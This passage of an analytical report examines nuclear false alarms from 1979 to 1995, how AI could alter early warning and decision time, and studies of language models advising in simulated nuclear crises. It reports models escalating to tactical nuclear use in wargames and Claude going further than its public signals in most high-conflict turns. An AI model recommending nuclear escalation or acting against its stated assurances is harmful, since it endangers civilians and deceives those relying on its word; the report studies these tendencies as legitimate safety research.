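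How the scenario reached the live display is less clear. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. In its account, simulation software being used for a test "inexplicably" fed the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

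Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed within a minute that something was wrong. They received some data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally but had detected nothing. The Pentagon still convened a "threat assessment conference", the second of three levels of emergency call, the third of which would have brought in the president. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, without the president. No nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown wrote that officers dismissed the threat in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

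The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, thought Brezhnev had a point, writing that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

The next serious alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The count soon rose to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had seen nothing, but in less than two minutes SAC still ordered bomber crews to start their engines so that the planes could escape if the attack was real. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screens also showed 200 missiles, and then another 220 that had supposedly landed. A command plane in the Pacific took off.

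The cause was a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's routine messages to other command centres. These messages normally reported zero missiles, but the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense to Carter, reports that the same equipment had caused a six-second false alarm on 28 May. After the first June alarm, engineers added a program to catch the error, but it did not detect the next one immediately, and bomber crews started their engines again on 6 June.

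According to Hart and Goldwater, officers realised within minutes on 3 June that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers matched no pattern a real attack would produce and differed between command centres. Ending the emergency conference still took 32 minutes, longer than a missile from Russia would have taken to arrive.

Accounts differ on how close these alarms came to causing a war. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning reporting 2,200 incoming missiles, and was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive places this call in November 1979, but the hour fits the alarm of 3 June 1980 better. Hart and Goldwater firmly deny that the United States came close to nuclear war in June 1980,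 and the evidence supports them, since officers doubted the data almost at once and Carter did not have to make a decision. But the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the Archive summarises, argues that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or relations had been tenser.

Such a coincidence could have happened on 15 March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The emergency conference ended after five minutes, when it became clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. If the faulty chip had produced its twos that night, the sensors would have been detecting real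 launches at the same time.

American precautions could also alarm the other side. Journalists asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see bomber crews preparing to take off and raise their own alert, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the false alarm came from sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The satellite, the base and the sun were almost exactly in line that night, so the satellite's infrared sensor registered the glare as rocket exhaust.

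Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, readings from other satellites in the same system matched the warning, and bad weather prevented him from confirming it visually. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made Petrov more suspicious, because he did not think the system could be that certain under the conditions. He had also spent weeks debugging the system's main computer. No radar had detected a missile, and he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50.

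The evidence does not establish the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Forden and colleagues think the warning may have gone to the General Staff automatically, so other officers might have questioned it too. Chatham House reports that the Soviet Union probably planned to launch only once it was under attack, rather than on warning. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, his superiors might have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces for a launch order. This would have been very dangerous at a time of such hostility, but a launch would have required further decisions.

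In January 1995, Russian radar picked up a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but it looked like an American Trident missile, which a submarine could have fired to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had written to Russia about the launch five weeks earlier, but it is unclear whether the letter reached the relevant authorities. By one account, Russia's foreign ministry failed to pass it on to the military. The radar operators soon saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

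President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects very different accounts of the incident. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. He notes that Russia's system is not designed to launch in response to a single missile, and rates the danger at three out of ten. Podvig's view seems more credible because he bases it on how the Russian system works and on conversations with people who knew it. Yeltsin also had political reasons to remind the West of his nuclear weapons.

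### How likely is an alarm to be real?

A leader deciding whether to believe an alarm needs to know how good the sensors are, but also how often attacks happen before any alarm is taken into account, which statisticians call the base rate. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, combines the two:

P(attack | alarm) = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

The left side is the probability that an attack is under way, given that an alarm has sounded. s is the share of real attacks that set off an alarm, f is the probability of a false alarm on a day without an attack, and π is the base rate, the probability of an attack on any given day. The top of the fraction is the probability of a true alarm on a given day, and the bottom is the probability of any alarm, true or false.

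Suppose the probability of an attack is 1 in 100,000 per day, and a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real base rate. A million days would bring about 10 attacks, nearly all of which would set off an alarm, and about 100 false alarms. An alarm would therefore have about a 9 percent chance of being real.

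If AI cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, there would still be about 10 true alarms in a million days, but only 10 false ones, so an alarm would have about a 50 percent chance of being real. Operators would therefore have more reason to believe each false alarm that remained.

Whether rarer false alarms reduce the total risk depends on how leaders respond to them. The number of launches caused by false alarms equals the number of false alarms multiplied by the share that leaders act on. If false alarms become ten times rarer, the risk falls unless leaders become at least ten times as likely to act on each one.

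If a leader's willingness to launch rose in proportion to the probability that an attack was real, the leader would be about five and a half times as likely to launch on each alarm from the improved system, because that probability would be 50 percent instead of 9. With a tenth as many false alarms, the total risk of a mistaken launch would still fall by about 45 percent. But if a leader would never launch at 9 percent and would always launch at 40 percent or more, the old system would never cause a mistaken launch, while the improved system would cause one every 274 years on average, a risk of about 0.4 percent a year. Real leaders are presumably somewhere between these extremes.

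If leaders already acted on more than a tenth of false alarms, cutting the number of false alarms tenfold would have to reduce the risk, because the share they act on could not rise tenfold to offset the cut. But no known false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, so the share is probably low now and has room to grow. Some growth is a reasonable expectation, given the finding that people accept more errors from consistently accurate machines. Too many false alarms are also dangerous. In his memorandum to Carter, Brown worried that repeated false alarms could cause officers to ignore a real warning.

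Hart and Goldwater's figures help show how often warnings were false. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 first-level conferences about possible threats to North America, roughly one every four days. They held four threat assessment conferences, one every 137 days, and had never held the highest-level conference, which includes the president. At the assumed base rate, the chance that a threat assessment conference concerned a real attack would have been about 1 in 740, so the officers were right to start out sceptical. A rate of one false alarm in 10,000 days would better describe alarms that got past them and reached the president.

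An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis, because an attack is more likely. If the daily chance of an attack rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the original system would have a 91 percent chance of being real instead of 9 percent. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, low tensions in 1979 made staff sceptical from the start. Soviet fears of a surprise attack made the 1983 warning more credible, as Chatham House points out.

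False intelligence can have the same effect on leaders without making an attack more likely. Suppose AI-written reports wrongly persuade a government that its rival is preparing to strike, so that it believes the base rate is 1 in 1,000 when the true rate is still 1 in 100,000. If a false alarm then sounded, leaders would judge it 91 percent likely to be real, although the correct figure was 9 percent. They could make this error even if the warning system contained no AI and its officers had told them exactly how reliable it was.

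### Why two sensors may count as one

AI might well reduce false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to discard false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare a heat signature with those of earlier launches, or detect a malfunctioning sensor.

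Such software might have helped with some of the historical alarms. A program that checked for implausible data should have caught the false twos that a faulty chip inserted into the missile counts, since these counts don't normally jump from 2 to 200 in seconds. The sunlight reflected off clouds in 1983 would have been harder to identify, because the satellite system was new and its designers had little experience of such reflections. Forden and colleagues note that Russia has since built up a large database of natural phenomena, which could help to train a model. Better image recognition would not have been enough to prevent the Norwegian rocket alarm, because the radar had detected a real rocket. Software that searched government correspondence for launch notices might have found Norway's letter, if it had reached the files.

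The 1979 test scenario is a harder case because it was designed to resemble a real attack. A model that examined only NORAD's display might have mistaken it for one. The officers recognized the false alarm because they could compare the display with data directly from the satellites and radars.

Combining these sources in one AI model could weaken this check. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for the military, plans to develop software that brings together satellite, radar and other intelligence data and finds connections that analysts might miss. Such software could help officers if it pointed out disagreements between the sensors. But if the same model interprets both, one mistake can make them appear to agree. The probability that both appear to confirm a false attack is then approximately:

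f = f₁f₂ + c

Here f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that each sensor gives a false alarm on a given day, independently of the other, and c is the probability that the model makes them both appear to report an attack. If the figures from the earlier data fusion example are read as daily rates, f₁f₂ is one in a million and c is one in 10,000. If the base rate is 1 in 100,000 and the system detects 99 percent of attacks, an alarm from the two sensors alone would be 91 percent likely to be real. Including the model's errors lowers that probability to about 9 percent.

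Leaders who believed that two independent sensors had confirmed an attack would therefore be far too confident. Making each sensor ten times more reliable would hardly help. Agreement by chance would become a hundred times rarer, but the model's error would still occur on one day in 10,000. Engineers would have to reduce that error or let officers see each sensor's own output.

The Soviet system had a similar weakness in 1983. Petrov's other satellites gave the same warning as the first, but they belonged to the same system and shared its computers, so this was weaker evidence than a radar track would have been. The Soviet Union apparently responded by placing a satellite in a different kind of orbit, over the Atlantic. This satellite viewed the American missile fields from another angle, so that sunlight could not dazzle it and the others at once.

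AI could also hide a fault by making conflicting data look consistent. In June 1980, different command centres saw different numbers of incoming missiles, which helped officers recognise the error. A model that reconciled the data might have sent every centre the same plausible report of an attack. Designers can prevent this by showing officers where the data disagree, but that makes the display harder to read quickly.

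### Time pressure before any launch

Most of a nuclear crisis would probably take place before anyone fired a nuclear missile. Governments would spend hours or days watching each other's forces, planning conventional strikes and deciding how to respond. If AI helps one side find targets and prepare attacks faster, the other side has less time to work out what is happening before its forces are at risk.

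Suppose one country needs a day to plan a strike on its rival's air bases. The rival's leaders could see the first preparations in the morning, meet in the afternoon and send a message that evening. If planning takes only an hour, they may have to move their aircraft, or authorise local commanders to fire, before they know whether an attack is coming. The first country then sees aircraft dispersing and commanders preparing to fire, and has its own reason to hurry.

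AI tools have sped up military planning, at least in exercises. In the US Air Force's DASH-2 experiment in 2025, they produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated about 30 times as many options as teams without them, according to the Air Force. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force cautioned that year that AI-generated plans in such trials were not always workable. The speed gain also applies only to drafting options. Officers must still choose one and move forces into place, so the whole attack speeds up by much less.

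Shanahan expects time pressure to make automation bias worse, because leaders in a real crisis may have no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence they receive. He also thinks that significantly faster nuclear decisions would probably do stability more harm than good, although AI could help in other ways, such as improving early warning. SIPRI makes a similar argument about conventional AI and considers the danger greatest for countries that can launch within minutes. Both arguments are plausible but rest mainly on reasoning about how people behave under pressure.

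Wargames with human players provide some evidence, though the most relevant large one concerned cyberattacks rather than AI. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes a game in which 580 players worked in teams to handle a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system was vulnerable to a cyberattack, and some received a way to attack the rival's system.

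In the game, learning of a vulnerability encouraged some teams to hand launch authority to lower-level commanders in advance or to automate parts of the process, but it did not make teams rush to use nuclear weapons. Teams that could attack the rival's command system tended to be overconfident and to plan more aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces. If fear of AI-assisted attacks worked the same way, the main danger would come from governments loosening their control over nuclear weapons, which would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely later. The game did not test whether faster planning has this effect, and its players could not feel the fear of people who might lose their country.

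### Can faster analysis give leaders more time?

Supporters of AI in decision support argue that it would give leaders more time, since work that now takes staff hours could take minutes. This is correct as long as the deadline stays the same:

time to decide = time until the deadline − time spent on analysis

A missile's flight time is fixed, so a faster assessment would leave the president more time to decide. In the table's example of a missile from Russia, the president has six minutes for the call, the briefing and the decision. If AI cut the officers' assessment from six minutes to two without making it less reliable, the president would have ten minutes. The extra four could be enough to call the radar stations again or try to reach the other government.

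In a conventional crisis, the time leaders have to decide depends partly on how quickly the rival can prepare an attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that each side needs 24 hours to prepare an attack and 10 hours to analyse what the other is doing, which leaves leaders 14 hours to decide. If AI cut one side's analysis to 2 hours and nothing else changed, its leaders would have 22 hours. But if AI also let the rival prepare its attack in 6 hours, those leaders would have only 4 hours.

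Neither side would gain by being the only one to give up AI. If its rival could prepare an attack in 6 hours, a government that still needed 10 hours for analysis would have to act before the analysis was finished. Both sides could therefore adopt AI for good reasons and end up with less time to decide than they had before. AI gives leaders more time only if it shortens analysis by more than it shortens the preparation of an attack. If preparing an attack took 18 hours with AI, for example, leaders would have 16 hours to decide, two more than before AI.

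Real figures for how much time AI saves the defender's analysts or the attacker are not public. AI probably saves more time for the analysts when the attacker has to move ships, troops or fuel, because software can't make a convoy travel much faster. The attacker gains more when its forces are already in position and only need targets, as American forces were at the start of the 2026 Iran war. Any time saved gives leaders longer to think only if headquarters passes it on to them instead of using it to attack more targets.

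Governments can sometimes choose to take time to check a warning even when they could act faster. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officers had to send bomber crews to their planes on any indication of a missile attack. After the false alarms, SAC told them that under most conditions they should first compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors.

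## What language models recommend in simulated crises

An officer with little time to answer a rival's move may ask a language model for options. Maven can already draft possible courses of action, and US Strategic Command wants software that quickly models possible missions. To find out what such tools might suggest, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries or asked them to advise real ones. The models ranged from almost never choosing to use nuclear weapons to doing so at nearly every opportunity.

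### The first experiments, in 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model govern eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy wrote out its private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Another model described the consequences, and the copies received that description in the next day's instructions. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no incident.

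The countries built up their armed forces in all three scenarios, and no model significantly reduced tensions over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2 percent of its actions in the neutral scenario, which came to 1.2 nuclear actions per run on average because the eight countries took so many actions. GPT-4-Base, which lacks the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, was the most violent model. About 7 percent of its actions were nuclear, and its explanation for one of them was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues point out that companies don't release models in this state, although users can sometimes undo the safety training of a released one.

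No people played this game, so it can't show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison. In the study, 214 people with national security expertise worked in 48 teams to advise the US president during a simulated confrontation with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same briefings and the same 21 options, none of them nuclear. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that it had misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia sailors, and planned a response.

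GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models were more cautious than the experts on some of the other actions and less cautious on others. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets.

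All three models were more aggressive when Lamparth and colleagues had them write out a discussion among the team's members before choosing. Without the discussion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had apparently been more cautious than the experts, and it brought them closer to the experts' level. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts. Some later papers oversimplify these results by citing the study as proof that models are more aggressive than experts.

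The written discussions were poor, with short statements and hardly any disagreement. Describing every team member as a strict pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change the choices. An officer who asked one of these models how a foreign leader would react might therefore have got much the same answer for a cautious leader as for a reckless one.

### Nuclear crisis games between newer models

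Payne, a professor at King's College London, published *AI Arms and Influence* in February 2026. The study gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash control of simulated nuclear arsenals and had them play 21 games against each other, with 329 turns in total. The two invented states were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army.

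In each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then publicly signalled its intentions and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The program revealed both actions at the same time. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The program showed the models only descriptions of the actions, but it gave each action a number and awarded territory to the side that chose the higher-numbered one. A lead of five points ended the game.

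Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even a threat, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that the escalation was accidental.

Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning strikes on military targets, in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). In 76 percent of the games, at least one side threatened to destroy cities, which counted as a strategic threat. Payne told Axios that the models "are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

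The 95 percent figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne counted every action numbered 450 or higher as tactical use, including two, 850 and 950, that are only threats against cities. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* took the figure to mean that a nuclear weapon exploded in 20 games. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made one of these threats when neither side had used a nuclear weapon. If these occurred in three different games and no strike followed, the correct figure would still be 17 of 21 games, or 81 percent.

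Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". The other two cases were accidents, in which the program raised GPT-5.2's chosen action to full war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a campaign of several tactical strikes, three steps below full war, in the other. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne blurs this distinction by writing that GPT had "proved willing" to reach the top step. The critique is right, though Payne's paper explains the accidents elsewhere. Both accidents ended the game immediately, so they don't show how GPT-5.2 would have reacted.

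GPT-5.2 still took a large risk by escalating to the final warning. That level is one step below strategic war, so any accident there starts the war. With a 10 percent chance of an accident each turn, a state that repeated the warning for five turns would have a 41 percent chance of starting a war it had not chosen.

No model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, not even a symbolic concession. The most peaceful action any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of all choices. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in. A simpler explanation is the game's rules, under which a state that conceded while its rival pressed on would lose territory and get nothing in return for avoiding a war.

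Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it went further than it had signaled in 60 to 70 percent of cases. A government that followed such advice would teach its rival not to believe its assurances.

### What deadlines changed

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, and the other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four of its matches against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. Its median peak escalation step per game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (in the range of threats against cities). It reached the tactical level or higher in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Claude won all six of its matches without a deadline but only two of six with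 one, partly because it expected GPT-5.2 to remain cautious.

In one game, the side holding more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat, then ordered a tactical strike and won.

The deadlines may not explain the whole change, because the games that had them also had more frightening scenarios. In one, the enemy was trying to overthrow the government, and the instructions included the line "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two effects. But he describes early rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back, so time pressure probably mattered as well. Testing every model on the same scenario with and without a deadline would settle this. It would be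 worth doing because a model that seems restrained without a time limit might give very different advice in a real crisis, where leaders often face one.

### A benchmark of 151 nuclear dilemmas

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from CSIS and the company Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* in August 2026. It tests models with single questions instead of long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about escalation, and the rest are about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping other countries from acquiring them. The team put different real countries in the decision-maker's role and varied the wording, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 answers.

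In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

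Jensen and colleagues see this as consistent with the taboo against using nuclear weapons, but worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could help normalize them. A threat can also be dangerous if the rival responds by raising its alert level.

A model's recommendations are hard to sum up. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended both no escalation (58 percent) and nuclear use (1.9 percent) more often than any other model. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the seven other models. A military that tested a model only on crises would learn little about its advice on treaties.

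### Asking the same question again

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

| Model | Escalation prompts on which all five answers agreed | Escalation prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
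| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Part of this variation comes from the test itself, because Jensen and colleagues listed the options in a new random order each time and used a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness. But ordinary chatbots also vary their answers, and planners who ask a question only once can't see the variation. If a model recommended a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a planner who asked once would probably miss that recommendation, and one who saw it might assume the model recommends it consistently. Asking several times and reporting how the answers split would be an easy precaution.

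Consistent advice can still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model, and it recommended nuclear use more often than any other. Inconsistency also appears outside multiple-choice questions. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Shrivastava and others in which rewording a military crisis simulation, or running it again, changed the models' decisions.

### Which country is asking

The decision-maker's country affected the results more than the wording did. On average, the eight models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Seven models chose them most often for North Korea, while the eighth, Claude, chose them most often for France and Pakistan.

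This may reflect real differences in countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues closely read a sample of answers, and a quarter of those for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But the models may also be repeating stereotypes from their training text. If US officers used such a model to play North Korea in a wargame, they could expect and plan for more nuclear threats than the real government would make.

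Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that an earlier benchmark by Jensen and others found the opposite pattern. That benchmark covered the use of force more generally, and the models it tested were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. The effect of a country's name therefore seems to depend on the models and the kind of question.

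Jensen and colleagues also told the models that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. In Payne's games with deadlines, it always reached the tactical level or higher, but in the benchmark it recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. Much of this difference must therefore come from how the studies were designed.

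One reason is that Payne's 95 percent is a share of games, while the benchmark's 2 percent is a share of answers. An average game in Payne's study included about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include at least one such choice. Payne's figures imply that between 4 and 11 percent of all choices were at the tactical level or higher, including the threats against cities. That is well above the benchmark's 2 percent, but much closer to it than 95 percent is.

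The incentives also differ, since the benchmark has no score or winner. Payne's rules gave territory to the more aggressive side, and even a threat could win the game. In one match, GPT-5.2 was almost four points behind on the second-to-last turn, threatened to destroy its rival's cities, and won by a knockout.

Payne's models also had to deal with the results of earlier moves. They remembered their rival's broken promises, and a side that used nuclear weapons usually faced a rival that didn't back down. The 30 steps let them approach nuclear use gradually. In the benchmark, every question starts afresh, and a model can recommend nuclear use only by picking it from five options. It can't propose a private message to the rival or request more intelligence. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the options in a small sample, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers, though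 most of the alternatives they gave resembled one of the original options.

Finally, Payne used invented states, and the instructions described one state's leader as unpredictable and willing to take high risks. The benchmark used real countries, which are associated with real policies, including promises of restraint.

The benchmark better indicates what a staff officer would see after asking a model for a single recommendation. Payne's games are more informative about how a crisis might develop if both governments kept following such advice, but only if the models they use prioritize winning as much as the rules of the game required.

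### Making models more cautious

If wording affects the advice, users may be able to make a model more cautious. Elbaum and Panter tested this with the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' game. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and measured escalation with a score that gives more weight to more violent actions.

Asking the model to write down ways to reduce tensions before it acted lowered the average score by 57 percent. Asking it to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others lowered the score by 28 percent, while giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 percent. A setting called "temperature" controls how randomly a model chooses among likely next words. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the score by 38 percent, and lowering it almost to zero cut the score by 48 percent.

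Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment, with one model and ten runs of each version, is too small to support this conclusion. Asking the model for ways to reduce tensions eliminated nuclear actions, but the ten original runs had included only about six in total. The experiment also did not measure whether the more cautious countries achieved their goals, so it can't distinguish good judgement from giving in too easily.

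A low temperature makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps if that answer is cautious. But if a model recommends a nuclear threat in 60 percent of runs, a very low temperature could make it do so nearly every time. The person writing the prompt can also word it to favour toughness instead of restraint.

### Reasoning in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language of the prompt also influenced the advice. Nine models received the same strategic problem in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised a country that had armed its nuclear weapons and had one move left in a contest with a rival that had none. A launch would guarantee victory with no risk of retaliation. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics.

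The table shows how often five of the models launched when the country they advised was losing, level with its rival, or already winning. Each figure is based on 30 runs.

| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
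| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

To find the cause, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, using scenarios where its country was already winning. With an English prompt, the model launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Changing only the language of the prompt had a much smaller effect. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned millions of deaths or the moral consequences of a launch. Touchent suggests this is because Japanese texts about nuclear weapons focus more on their victims, which is plausible, but outsiders can't inspect the training data to check.

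The same experiment showed another effect that could matter more to an English-speaking military. Given the English prompt with no instruction about language, Claude Sonnet launched in 40 percent of runs. When it was also told to think and write its analysis in English, it launched in 93 percent. It would presumably have used English anyway, so no officer would regard the added instruction as important.

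Japanese is therefore not a reliable safeguard. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Other languages sometimes made launches more frequent. In French, Gemini Pro launched in every run it was already winning, compared with 53 percent in English. Touchent did not test Chinese, Russian, Hindi or Urdu, so the results provide little evidence about the advice that officials in most other nuclear-armed states would receive in their own languages.

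The launch rates are a poor guide to what the models would advise in a real crisis. Touchent designed the scenario so that launching was the winning move, and presented it as an academic game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. The differences between languages are more informative, because the scenario was the same in each. Claude translated the prompts, which could have affected its own results, but Gemini Pro also became more cautious in Japanese.

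### From a model's advice to a leader's decision

The main objection to all these experiments is that no state lets a language model play president. Payne says so too, and argues that the research matters because models may influence the choice of targets or the assessment of a crisis. The experiments measure what models tend to recommend. What happens next depends on the people who receive the advice, and a simple formula shows what is missing:

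P = (1 − w)h + wm

Suppose that in a given situation an AI adviser recommends a nuclear threat 20 percent of the time, and that a leader adopts its recommendation 10 percent of the time and otherwise decides independently. If the leader would make the threat 5 percent of the time without the adviser, the adviser raises the probability to 6.5 percent. If the leader would make it 30 percent of the time alone, the adviser lowers the probability to 29 percent.

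The benchmark estimates m, but nobody has measured h or w for real leaders in a nuclear crisis, so it is unclear whether the models' advice would make nuclear threats more or less likely. The formula also leaves out influence at earlier stages. Even if a model did not persuade a president of anything, it could influence which three options the president's staff present.

Some newer studies compare models with people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with teams of students at US universities in four simulations, including a crisis over Taiwan and a dispute over Greenland. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) puts eight models in a simulated Greenland crisis and compares their actions with those of governments in territorial disputes between superpowers from 1945 to 2015. Such comparisons help to estimate h, but they don't show how a leader responds to a model's advice.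 They are also imperfect because the students risk nothing and the past governments faced different circumstances.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning experienced officials to play a crisis with an AI adviser, a human adviser or no adviser. The officials would record a decision before and after hearing the advice, which would show how often it changed their minds. Researchers could also secretly instruct some of the AI advisers to favour restraint and others to favour force. If the decisions of the officials they advised differed little between the two groups, the models' tendencies would matter much less than the wargames suggest. Giving half the officials a deadline would show whether people rely on the advice more when they are short of time.

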